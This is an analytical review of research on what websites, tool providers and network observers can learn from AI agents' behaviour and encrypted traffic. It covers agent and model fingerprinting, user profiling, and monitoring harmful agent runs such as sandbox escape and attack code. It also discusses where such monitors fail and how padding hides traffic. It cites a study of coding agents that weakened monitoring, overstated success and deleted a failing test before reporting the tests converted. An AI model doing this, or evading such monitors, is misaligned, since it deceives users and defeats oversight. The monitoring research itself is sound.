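Unlike an internet provider, a website's operator can read an agent's whole visit to the site. The operator's records contain full page addresses, search terms and anything the agent enters in a form, and a script on the page can also record clicks, typing, scrolling and pauses. If the agent working for the woman who takes lithium searched the drug-information site for "lithium ibuprofen", the operator could read both words.

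A company that provides a tool can also read its whole exchange with the agent. The agent calls the tool by name and sends it arguments, such as a search query or the start and end points of a journey, and the tool returns a result.

Websites and tool providers don't have the user's full instructions or any record of what the agent does elsewhere, so they can't be sure what a pause halfway through a task means.

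Operators can use the information they do have to manage automated visitors, by working out whether each visitor is a person, a script or an agent. They can also use it to profile the people who sent the agents, by working out what they want.

### Telling agents from people

Sites want to recognise agents to limit scraping and fraud, keep their visitor statistics accurate, or charge for access. Many detection systems sort visitors into humans and bots, and agents fit neither class well. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Of four classifiers trained only on humans and bots, three labelled 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added agents as a third class and retrained the classifiers, they detected every agent session. However, the people in this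 data were solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read articles, so a classifier could have learned to distinguish the activities as well as the visitors.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where people and agents did the same tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 between them. A classifier then labelled each visitor as a person or as a specific agent. Using only attributes of the browser, such as its screen size and fonts, it reached an F1 of 0.82. Three of the agents could look identical on these attributes. Using only behaviour on the page, the classifier reached 0.999, and using both it made no mistakes.

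Most of the difference between people and agents came from the way agents operate a browser. The agents' cursors jumped straight to their targets and their text appeared faster than anyone could type it, while the students moved the cursor across the page and typed at an uneven pace. Choudhary and colleagues likewise traced the signal in their data to the automation software that carries out an agent's actions, and found no evidence of the model's reasoning in that signal. A site that recognises an agent this way therefore learns almost nothing about the agent's plan.

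The near-perfect scores also depended on familiar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those attributes largely reflected the few machines the researchers used, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the machines. Using behaviour alone, the classifier took about three minutes to reach full accuracy, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. Adding browser attributes cut this to about one minute.

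The test is too small to show how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent. It used a held-out fifth of the visits, or about 109 visits by students. If the classifier's true false-positive rate were 2.7%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 109 visits.

Wang and colleagues also tested the free AI-blocking controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. This shows that blocking rules that rely on agents identifying themselves let most browsing agents through. The test is weaker evidence of which detector is better, because FP-Agent had trained on these seven agents and the test left out Cloudflare's paid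 products.

### Evidence from different parts of a visit

A site has some evidence about a visitor before the visitor does anything on the page. The visitor's software has to set up an encrypted connection, and each request carries headers that describe the browser and the kind of content it wants. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared this evidence with timing and with behaviour on the page. Their system, MARK, recorded six agents making 30 visits each to a site with seven test pages. It also recorded 30 people, and 30 visits by each of three ordinary crawlers, which are programs that follow links and download pages. The classifier had to name the source of each visit, with the following results:

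| Evidence from the whole visit | Accuracy | F1 for people | F1 for the Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.857 | 0.542 | 0.900 |
| Connection set-up | 0.767 | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Request headers | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The crawlers produced no behaviour on the page, so the last row covers only people and agents. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were almost indistinguishable by their connections and headers, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from either. Using timing, it separated these three agents well but was poor at recognising people.

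Timing was also slow to become useful, because a site needs many requests to establish a visitor's timing pattern. After three requests, timing alone gave an average F1 of about 30%, while all the evidence together gave above 60%. Connections and headers provided most of the useful evidence early on, and behaviour became more informative as the visit continued.

Two features of the experiment probably raised the scores. All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so a classifier could partly recognise people by that machine. When Kang and colleagues removed details that might identify a visitor's machine or network, the F1 score for recognising people from connection evidence fell from 0.966 to 0.836. The behaviour score remained perfect, but the classifier's evidence included which test pages a visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run.

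Kang and colleagues suggest that the four agents that skipped a page list all the pages before they start and then tend to drop the last one, while the other two plan one step at a time. If that is right, a site can sometimes learn how an agent plans as well as how it clicks. But the researchers inferred this from a single omission, and an agent could also skip a page because it ran out of time or judged its task complete.

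In the same study, seven of ChatGPT's 30 visits took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. The researchers think the agent was probably waiting for a confirmation or reasoning at length, but they could not tell which from the site's records.

### Admitting agents and keeping out scripts

Some sites welcome agents but want to exclude simple scripts, which can send huge numbers of requests at almost no cost. An emerging standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove who operates it by cryptographically signing its requests. Signing is voluntary, and at least four of the seven agents in the FP-Agent study did not do it. A signature also proves only identity. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script could use an agent's credentials, so they looked for evidence that a language model was actually involved in the visit.

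The study covered 720 visits to complete three shopping tasks, made by 12 people, three agent set-ups and six kinds of scripted bot. Four classifiers distinguished people, agents and scripted bots with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks left out of their training data. This is better than FP-Agent's result on new tasks using behaviour alone, but distinguishing three groups is easier than distinguishing eight kinds of visitor, as FP-Agent had to. Twelve people are also too few to represent the public.

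Xu and Li also tried asking visitors a question about a short report, which should be easy for a language model but hard for a simple script. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. A correct answer suggests that a language model took part, but doesn't show whose task it is working on or why.

Researchers who run online surveys have a similar problem when participants let a language model answer for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording keystrokes and mouse movements to flag these participants. It also notes that newer models have begun to vary their mouse movements, which would make them harder to flag. Wang and colleagues say the gap between agents and people on websites may also narrow as agents learn to imitate human behaviour.

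### Which model drives the agent

A site that knows its visitor is an agent can try to identify the language model behind it, as an eavesdropper can from the packets of a streamed reply. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same agent software, so that software differences could not reveal which model was running. Each model worked through 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon while a script recorded its actions on the pages. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify the model from these records.

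The paper reports an F1 of up to 96% and in one place calls it a macro F1, an average over all the models. The detailed results show that 96% was the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. The main classifier's macro F1 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set. That is still about ten times the score from guessing, and even the hardest model to recognise scored 45% on its worst set.

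These scores apply only when the classifier has trained on the same agent software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested it on different software, accuracy fell to near chance, although training on both kinds restored it to between 74% and 81%. The task also mattered. A classifier trained on one set of tasks and tested on the other set from the same site had a macro F1 of 41% to 56%. The classifier evidently learned to recognize the combination of a model, its software and its task.

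The classifier also had trouble recognising when a model was one it hadn't been trained on. For most models it did better than chance, but often not by much. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as new on three of the four sets. An operator who keeps using such a classifier would therefore sometimes attribute a newly released model's visits to an older one.

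Identification required a fairly long visit. On average, the macro F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. The most useful evidence was timing, particularly how long a model waited between actions and how much those waits varied. But when the researchers added random delays and retrained the classifier on the altered records, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did.

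A site might want to identify an agent's model to block it or serve it different pages. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned about hostile sites, which could choose a manipulation known to work on that model or show false information only to agents that use it. Someone checking the site with a different model might see nothing wrong. The experiments measured identification but did not test whether identifying the model makes such attacks more successful.

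### What an agent's choices reveal about its task

To decide whether to admit an agent, a site only needs evidence of what kind of visitor it is. To profile the agent's user, the site needs evidence of what the agent is looking for, and the agent's choices are better evidence of that than its timing.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* compared an agent's link choices with its timing as evidence of its plans. The researchers played a hostile site trying to work out which of four subtasks the agent was pursuing. When the agent produced a signal, its choice of link revealed the subtask in 93.8% of trials and its timing in 58.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Timing also failed to produce a signal more often than link choice did. If those failures count as errors, the success rates are about 93% for link choice and 51% for timing.

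Which link an agent follows depends mainly on what it needs to know, while its timing also depends on the speed of the model, the server and the network. This is consistent with the finding that timing helps to identify a model, because the model affects the timing of everything the agent does, while the current subtask may hardly affect it.

Both percentages come from conditions that favoured the observer. The researchers set up the pages to elicit these signals, so the figures do not measure how much an agent's choices or natural pauses reveal on an ordinary page. The right answer was also always among the four candidates. With 16 candidates, accuracy from choices fell to 50%, compared with about 6% for guessing. When the candidates overlapped in meaning, it fell to 13%.

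A series of choices can reveal a good deal, though each one reveals only a little. The researchers tested this on four agents with three language models each. Their system recovered the main concepts in users' questions with an average F1 of 0.89 on one collection and 0.79 on another. Over longer conversations, it recovered facts about the users, such as their location or employment, with an average F1 of 0.80. These averages exclude runs in which the agent left no usable trail (6% of the first collection and 17% of the second). Scores also varied between users, from zero to above 0.9.

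A language model wrote the reconstructions, so it might have produced plausible questions without learning much from the agent. The researchers checked this with one agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. On the first collection, the F1 for concepts was 0.81 with the agent's real choices, 0.10 with random choices, and 0.13 with only general information about the subject area. Nearly all the evidence therefore came from the agent's choices. Four existing defences for agents made little difference, since following a relevant link is normal behaviour and sends out no private text.

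### Profiling users from tool calls

A tool provider can collect this kind of evidence without setting anything up, because agents send it arguments whenever they call its tools. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a provider could infer about users just by keeping the calls it receives. Its benchmark, PrivacyTrace, has 1,000 invented users with 17 attributes each, including citizenship and religion. An agent did four tasks for each user, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. It used real tools from 25 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 tool calls.

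The researchers then gave a language model the calls from one run and told it to fill in all 17 attributes. It got 26.25% of them right, compared with 17.97% without the calls, because some answers are common enough to guess. For an average user, the calls raised the number of correct attributes from about 3.1 to 4.5. Three other language models scored between 25% and 28%.

Four of the 17 attributes were exact identifiers, such as a name or an email address, and the model got only 35 of 16,000 of these right. Without them, its success rate works out at about 34% when it could see the calls and at most 23.5% by guessing. The low score on identifiers offers limited reassurance, because the researchers deliberately kept identifiers out of the tasks, while an agent booking a real flight has to give the airline the passenger's name.

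To find out where the evidence lay, Duan and colleagues gave the model different parts of the record:

| What the model received | Attributes correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 17.97% |
| Names and descriptions of the tools, and the order of the calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus the arguments but no results | 27.71% |
| The full record | 26.25% |

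Using the pattern of tool use, the model did worse than guessing, perhaps because weak clues led it away from the most common answers. The arguments provided the most evidence, and the results provided somewhat less. Adding the results to the arguments did not help, perhaps because results often include alternatives that have nothing to do with the user, such as hotels the agent found but did not book.

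This is a stronger version of the point about choices and timing, although the study did not test timing. AgentPrint inferred people's occupations from the set of agents they used, so patterns of use can reveal something about a person. But reading an agent's requests gives much better evidence than knowing only which tools it called and in what order.

Even the calls to one provider were informative. The model scored 24.24% with the calls to a single server and 32.77% when it could link a user's runs across all four areas. A company that runs a gateway between agents and many tools could link runs this way, but a single tool provider usually could not. Scores also varied by task, from 21.57% for career learning to 31.86% for shopping.

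Real users might reveal more or less than these invented ones. The language model that planned each task was given the user's full profile, so the tasks may fit the users more closely than everyday requests would. Even when the provider can read a question, it can't tell from the question whether a patient or a pharmacist is asking.

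## Whether traffic separates harmful tasks from ordinary ones

A company's security team would like to know if an agent on its network is attacking a website or writing malicious software, though it doesn't need to know what every agent is working on. Li and colleagues published ANT in October 2026 to measure how much such a team could learn from encrypted traffic.

ANT contains 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, with the traffic of each run stored alongside information from the agent's own log. The researchers used three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) with five language models between them. An average run opened 89 connections. The tasks fall into five scenarios, one of which consists of harmful work:

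| Scenario | Tasks | Examples | Runs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and data work | 4 | Fixing bugs, reviewing code, analysing data | 35 |
| General questions | 6 | Finding facts on the web and combining them | 72 |
| Scientific evidence | 5 | Checking a claim against published papers | 60 |
| Operating applications | 2 | Shopping or posting on a site, using a calendar | 22 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 3 | Writing attack code, escaping a sandbox, breaking into a web application | 20 |

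In the second harmful task, the agent runs Python code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do, and tries to get past those limits.

Li and colleagues trained 13 existing classifiers on part of the collection and tested them on 209 other runs. They tested whether each classifier could identify harmful runs and the scenario each run belonged to. They also tested whether eight of the classifiers could identify the kind of step the agent was taking at a given moment. Five of the classifiers come from research on encrypted traffic in general. These classify one connection at a time, and the researchers combined the results to classify the whole run. The other eight come from website fingerprinting and treat the run as one long sequence of packets.

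### Recognising the kind of work and its steps

The best classifier, NetMamba, identified the right scenario in 72.7% of runs, and the worst did so in 43.1%. Answering "general questions" every time would have been right in 34%. The classifiers mostly confused general questions with scientific evidence. Together, the 13 classifiers labelled 35.1% of the scientific runs as general questions and 22.8% of the general ones as scientific. In both, the agent searches, reasons and writes an answer. Connections in the scientific runs lasted 59.5% longer on average and carried 37.4% more packets, but the classifiers used these differences unreliably, so a better classifier might do better on the same recordings.

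Single steps were harder to identify. The eight classifiers had to assign 2,101 stretches of traffic to 47 groups, such as searching, reading a file or checking an error, and their accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. Always answering "search" would have been right 25% of the time. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the stretches but more than 91% of every classifier's correct answers.

Many of the steps that would most interest a security team are rare in the test set. It contained 50 stretches of SQL injection, an attack on a website's database, but only eight of sandbox probing, five attempts to exploit a weakness and two attempts to bypass a restriction. An accuracy of 0.46 over all the groups gives almost no indication of how often a classifier would recognise these rare steps.

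The observer in this test also had help that a real one would lack, because Li and colleagues used the agents' session logs to mark where each step began and ended. Someone with only the packets would first have to work out those boundaries, and mistakes there would lower the scores further.

Some of the errors may come from the labels. A language model described the steps it found in the logs, and the researchers sorted the resulting 3,295 descriptions into 47 groups by similarity. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, agreement between the groupings was about 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the groups are this unstable, a classifier that predicts "search" for a step labeled "browser fetch" may be only slightly wrong.

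Even an observer who identified every step correctly could not always tell what kind of work the steps belonged to. Five equally likely scenarios create 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and Li and colleagues calculated that one correctly labelled step, drawn at random from a run, supplies 0.77 bits about the scenario. The evidence adds up over a run of about 13 steps, but differences between runs of the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in the mix of steps.

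### Harmful or not

All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. That is an undemanding standard, since never raising an alarm would have scored 90.4%. Seven of the 13 found fewer than half of the harmful runs. The published rates work out to these counts for seven of the classifiers:

| Classifier | What it judges | Harmful runs found, of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, of 189 | Accuracy |
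|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWF | Whole run | 3 | 3 | 0.904 |
| FlowLens | Single connections | 4 | 0 | 0.923 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | Single connections | 5 each | 0 | 0.928 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | Single connections | 6 each | 0 | 0.933 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Whole run | 17 | 2 | 0.976 |

NetMamba was the best at identifying scenarios but one of the worst at detecting harmful runs, so how well a model recognises ordinary work does not reliably predict whether it can detect misuse.

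AWF and Deep Fingerprinting both classify traffic from the sequence of packet directions, yet one found three harmful runs and the other found 17. A weak result from one classifier therefore doesn't prove that the traffic lacks the information needed to identify harmful runs.

Tik-Tok, the most accurate of the 13 in the table at 0.981, is a version of Deep Fingerprinting that uses the times of the packets as well as their order. It made four mistakes on this test set, and Deep Fingerprinting made five. A larger test might show a benefit from timing, but there is little sign here that an agent's pauses distinguished harmful runs from ordinary ones.

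### Harm that crosses the network and harm that doesn't

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the attacks on the web application but no malicious code generation or sandbox evasion. Each detected five or six runs, so the test set must have contained about six web attacks and about 14 runs of the other two kinds.

An agent attacks a web application by scanning it, sending it hostile requests and reading the responses. This creates network traffic that a person looking something up would not produce. Encryption hides the contents of the requests but not that the agent is making them.

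Malicious code is harmful because of what it does and what it is for, and encryption hides both. To someone watching the encrypted traffic, an agent writing a program that steals passwords looks much like one writing a program that stores them. Both agents send requests to the model, receive text, and run something on their own machines. Li and colleagues found that malicious coding runs differed from normal ones mainly in their repeated attempts to bypass security, their calls to the model, and their changes of strategy.

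That difference is spread over the whole run, which probably explains why the classifiers that judge single connections missed it. For three of the four, the researchers used a majority vote, so a run counted as harmful only if most of its connections looked harmful. A web attack can produce many unusual connections, but in a malicious coding run each call to the model may look ordinary, and only the number and order of the calls would stand out.

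Some of the classifiers that use the whole run did much better. Li and colleagues single out Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM for performing relatively well on all three harmful tasks. Deep Fingerprinting's total of 17 means it must have found at least 11 of the roughly 14 runs that were not web attacks. The researchers conclude that abusive behaviour leaves identifiable signatures in network traffic. That is right for these recordings, but it doesn't establish what the signatures indicate.

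### Intent or the habits of the test tasks

Every harmful run in the test set came from one of three tasks, and the classifiers had trained on other runs of all three. The harmless runs came from 17 tasks that were also in the training data. A classifier could therefore label a run harmful by recognising its task, just as it might recognise bug fixing, without detecting anything that malicious tasks have in common.

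The 3,114 runs came from only 659 individual problems, which different agents and models attempted in turn. Li and colleagues randomly assigned the runs of each task to training or testing, so the two sets can share individual problems as well as types of task.

A related experiment shows how much this can matter. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tried to detect sessions in which an attacker had tampered with what an agent sent to its tools or what the tools returned. The main dataset had 80 tasks, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One version of the detector used only metadata (tool names, response lengths and a number computed from the arguments), while another used the text of the arguments and responses.

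Zavrak tested both versions with sessions divided at random, and again with entire tasks kept out of training. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Sessions divided at random | New tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

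A detector given only metadata lost most of its apparent ability to detect attacks when the tasks were new. Different tasks use different tools, and the detector had learned which combinations of tools went with attacked sessions in the training data, which Zavrak calls task memorisation. The attacks mainly changed the content of the calls, not their structure.

These figures don't transfer directly to ANT. Zavrak's metadata came from records of tool calls instead of packets and included no timing. The attackers in that study were also outsiders interfering with an agent's work, whereas in ANT the harmful instructions are the agent's assigned task, so harmful traffic has more opportunity to differ from ordinary traffic. The score of 0.640 is rough because results varied widely between repetitions. But a random split evidently can make a weak detector look good, and ANT's test used one.

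Besides the task, a classifier might recognise other things by mistake. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes how classifiers of encrypted traffic learn shortcuts, which are details that happen to go with a label in one dataset but have nothing to do with its meaning. Its example is a timestamp field that uniquely identified mobile apps in some datasets but is useless where devices randomise it or switch it off. Li and colleagues guarded against some shortcuts by masking addresses and keeping each run's traffic together. But *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) points out that splitting data by group removes only the kinds of overlap that the chosen grouping covers.

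ANT may have at least one other shortcut. For safety, the researchers ran the attacks inside isolated containers and used simulated local services for harmless tasks that would have changed data on real sites. If a container or a simulated service affected the packets, a classifier could have learned to recognise the laboratory setup. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends analysing such factors systematically and tracing a classifier's predictions back to the features that produced them.

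Li and colleagues ran a check of this sort on scenarios. When they blanked out the traffic of one step that was typical of a run's task, average accuracy fell by 6.95 percentage points, compared with 3.77 points for a less typical step. The guesses about scenarios therefore rested partly on activity from the work itself. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the classifiers relied on to find harmful runs.

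The web attacks raise a different problem, because legitimate security testing can produce similar traffic. The target was OWASP Juice Shop, an application with deliberate security flaws for people to practise finding. ANT counts these runs as harmful, but a student doing the exercises or a tester hired by a site's owner would send the same kinds of requests. The traffic doesn't show whether the person has permission, which is what distinguishes a test from an attack. A company whose own staff use agents to test its websites would have to expect an alarm each time or tell the system in advance which tests it had approved.

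ANT therefore addresses only part of the argument that traffic can reveal a harmful intention, mainly the first two of its five premises. For some kinds of harm, agents doing harmful work behaved differently from agents doing ordinary work, and the difference was still detectable in encrypted traffic. In every case the agent was doing harm that the user had asked for, so no agent was hiding an aim from its user. The researchers also left out runs in which the agent only refused, so the results don't show whether a classifier would notice a harmful request that the agent turned down.

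A more demanding test would train the classifiers on two of the harmful tasks and check whether they recognised the third. It would also include harmless work that produces similar traffic, such as approved security testing or a long debugging session with repeated failures. A classifier that passed would have learned something more general than the traffic patterns of three benchmarks, although it still could not tell an approved security test from an attack.

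### When harmful runs are rare

Deep Fingerprinting's precision of 89% depends on a test set in which about one run in ten was harmful. Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. At the same rates, the classifier would find 85 of the 100 harmful runs. It would also flag 2 in every 189 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 1,057. Precision would then be

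85 ÷ (85 + 1,057) ≈ 7%

and reviewers would examine about 12 harmless runs for every harmful one.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 description of this problem in intrusion detection, and argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. The 10,000-to-1 projection in the Whisper Leak experiment used the same arithmetic.

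Both of Deep Fingerprinting's rates are uncertain, the false-positive rate especially, since it rests on two runs. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, recommends that researchers who have counted fewer than ten false positives report a lower limit on precision, using an upper limit on the false-positive rate known as the Wilson bound:

f_max = [f + z²/2n + z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

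Here f is the observed rate, n is the number of harmless cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Wang's worked example also has two false positives, but among 50,000 harmless cases. With 1,000 harmless visits for each sensitive one, the correction lowers the apparent precision from 90% to "at least 70%".

ANT has 189 harmless test runs, so the correction is much larger. The observed rate is 1.1%, with a lower bound of 0.3% and an upper bound of 3.8%. The observed recall of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall of 64% to 95%. The last column below combines the unfavourable ends of both ranges, then the favourable ends.

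| Share of runs that are harmful | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 952 | 90% | 65% to 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 1,048 | 45% | 15% to 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 1,057 | 7% | 2% to 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 or 9 | 1,058 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3% |

At one harmful run in 1,000, most alarms would be false even in the favourable case.

The five classifiers that judged single connections raised no false alarms in 189 runs. By the same formula, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms in the example. Four of the five would also miss malicious code and sandbox evasion if they performed as they did in the test.

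The ranges in the table account only for chance and assume that a company's harmless runs resemble ANT's, which they may not. In the test set, 132 of the 189 harmless runs answered general or scientific questions, and only 35 involved coding or data work, the category closest to two of the three harmful tasks. If both of Deep Fingerprinting's false alarms were among those 35, its false-positive rate for such work was nearly 6%, and a software company could expect far more false alarms than the table shows. If neither was, the company might see fewer. Two false alarms are little evidence, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* makes a good case for studying false alarms as closely as correct ones.

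If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier with a recall of 85% needs a false-positive rate below about 0.085%, or one in 1,175, for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier meets this limit, researchers would have to test it on about 3,500 harmless runs without a single false alarm. ANT contains fewer runs than that, even counting the ones used for training.

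More training data might lower the false-positive rate. In their study of real Tor traffic, Shadbeh and colleagues increased the number of background recordings used to train Deep Fingerprinting from 2,000 to 20,000. The false-positive rate fell from about 0.8% to about 0.2%, with recall held at 90%. If a classifier of agent traffic reached a false-positive rate of 0.2% with 85% recall, its precision in the one-in-1,000 example would rise from 7% to 30%, but most of its alarms would still be false.

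The rates may also worsen when a classifier is used somewhere other than where it was trained. Shadbeh and colleagues tested this by training on page visits from a computer in Australia and testing on visits from one in Canada. Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores timing, still had an F1 of 0.939, and Tik-Tok reached 0.872. Two other classifiers that depend more on timing scored below 0.05, although both had scored above 0.95 when trained and tested on traffic from both countries.

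Deep Fingerprinting's recall also fell with time, from 95% to 58% six months after training, because the web pages had changed. It is unknown how quickly a classifier of harmful agent runs would go out of date. ANT recorded its traffic on two servers and used the same agent programs for training and testing.

How rare harmful runs are depends on who is using the agents. There is no good count of harmful requests, but Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, counted agents' own misconduct by using a language model to review 8,600 real coding sessions. The review found severe attempts to weaken monitoring or review in 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection and 0.0% of those at the research organisation Transluce. For severe overstatement of success, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%. If rates can differ this much between two groups of programmers, precision measured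 at one company is a poor guide to precision at another.

At a base rate of 1.9%, Deep Fingerprinting's rates would give a precision of 61%, but those rates describe how well it recognised three kinds of cyberattack. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent asked to convert a set of software tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported the tests as converted. Deleting a file on the user's own machine sends nothing across the network, and a false sentence in the final summary takes up about as many bytes as a true one.

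## Padding, batching and decoys: how patterns are hidden and at what cost

Most people who use agents are not attacking anything, and for them the leaks in encrypted traffic are a privacy problem. Providers and researchers have tried several ways to reduce these leaks, each of which changes a different part of the traffic.

| Defence | What it obscures | What an observer can still use | Main cost |
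|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: adding filler to messages | The size of each message | The number and timing of messages | Bandwidth |
| Batching: sending several tokens together | The sizes of single tokens and the gaps between them | Total size, duration and the order of calls | Delay |
| Injected packets: mixing fake messages with real ones | Sizes and gaps | The real messages, which are still in the record | Bandwidth |
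| Decoys: running extra tasks beside the real one | Which activity is the user's | The real visits, which are still in the record | Extra agent runs |
| Task-independent fetching: downloading every linked page | Which link the agent wanted | The starting page and any later downloads | Extra downloads |

The surest protection would be to send messages of one size at a fixed rate, whatever the agent was doing. The traffic would look the same for every task, so the mutual information between task and traffic would be zero. But if a five-minute run included one 10-megabyte download that took 10 seconds, keeping up that speed throughout would mean sending 300 megabytes. A slower fixed rate would use less bandwidth but make the download take much longer. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that this approach gives strong protection but prefer defences that don't delay the reply. They also describe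 NetShaper, a compromise that reshapes traffic at regular intervals and lets its operator choose how much bandwidth and delay to accept in exchange for a provable limit on how much information leaks.

### Hiding the sizes and gaps in a reply

Padding every word of "Take it with food" to 16 characters would hide the lengths 4, 2, 4 and 4, but not the number of words. Sending the unpadded words in pairs would show an observer only two lengths, 6 and 8.

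OpenAI and Microsoft add filler of random length. This blurs the size of each message, but the blur partly averages out over a long reply. If σ is the standard deviation of the filler in one message, the uncertainty over n messages is

σ√n

Suppose each message carries one token plus 0 to 16 characters of filler, with every filler length equally likely. The standard deviation of the filler length is then 4.9 characters, more than the 4.5 characters of an average token, so an observer learns little about a token from a single message. But over a reply of 400 tokens, the observer can subtract the average filler and estimate the length of the whole text, about 1,800 characters, with a typical error of 98 characters. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that such cumulative sizes, together with timing, explain why padding did not stop their Whisper Leak classifier.

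They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, and measured each by the classifier's AUPRC, on which guessing scores about 50%:

| Defence | How they tested it | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Real traffic from Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | Simulation on recorded OpenAI traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | Simulation on recorded OpenAI traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

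GPT-4o mini was a deliberately hard case because it was very exposed and the defences helped it unusually little. Injecting fake packets protected some other models better. When the classifier used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1, but rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0% to 81.7%. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the volume of traffic.

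A drop of four or five points in a classifier's score can matter a great deal when the observer is looking for a rare topic. In the main Whisper Leak results, the classifier scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and 93.4% on the same model from Microsoft, both unpadded. At a recall of 20%, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one sought, the projected precision was 100% for OpenAI's service and 1.5% for Microsoft's. A defence that lowered the score by a similar amount could therefore turn a useful surveillance tool into one that raises mostly false alarms.

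Microsoft's claim that its padding has reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk is plausible, but the published scores don't establish it. McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic to test the padding. The classifier scored 97.5% on the unpadded traffic in that collection, while the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the same unpadded service in the main experiment. This difference is larger than the effect of the padding. Comparing padded and unpadded scores within the new collection is still fair, but precision projected from the old collection may not apply to the new one.

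### Why larger batches do not always protect

In the simulations, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models. Services that already grouped tokens did less well:

| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% |

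Nova Pro sent about one token per message but leaked less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent 55, so something other than batch size must affect the leak. The simulation also put the same number of packets in every batch. A real service may send more tokens together when the text is easy to predict, as with speculative decoding, and then the size of each batch also leaks information.

Batching delays text, because the first token in a batch has to wait for the last. Pouryousef and colleagues measured median gaps between packets of about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, the first token in a batch of five would wait between 0.08 and 0.2 seconds, which a reader would hardly notice. In a batch of 55, it would wait between 1 and 2.8 seconds, and the text would appear in jumps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, who developed NetEcho, say that services keep their batches small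 so that text appears smoothly.

### Which providers have added protection

When Cloudflare began padding replies in 2024, the change automatically covered every customer of its model-hosting service.

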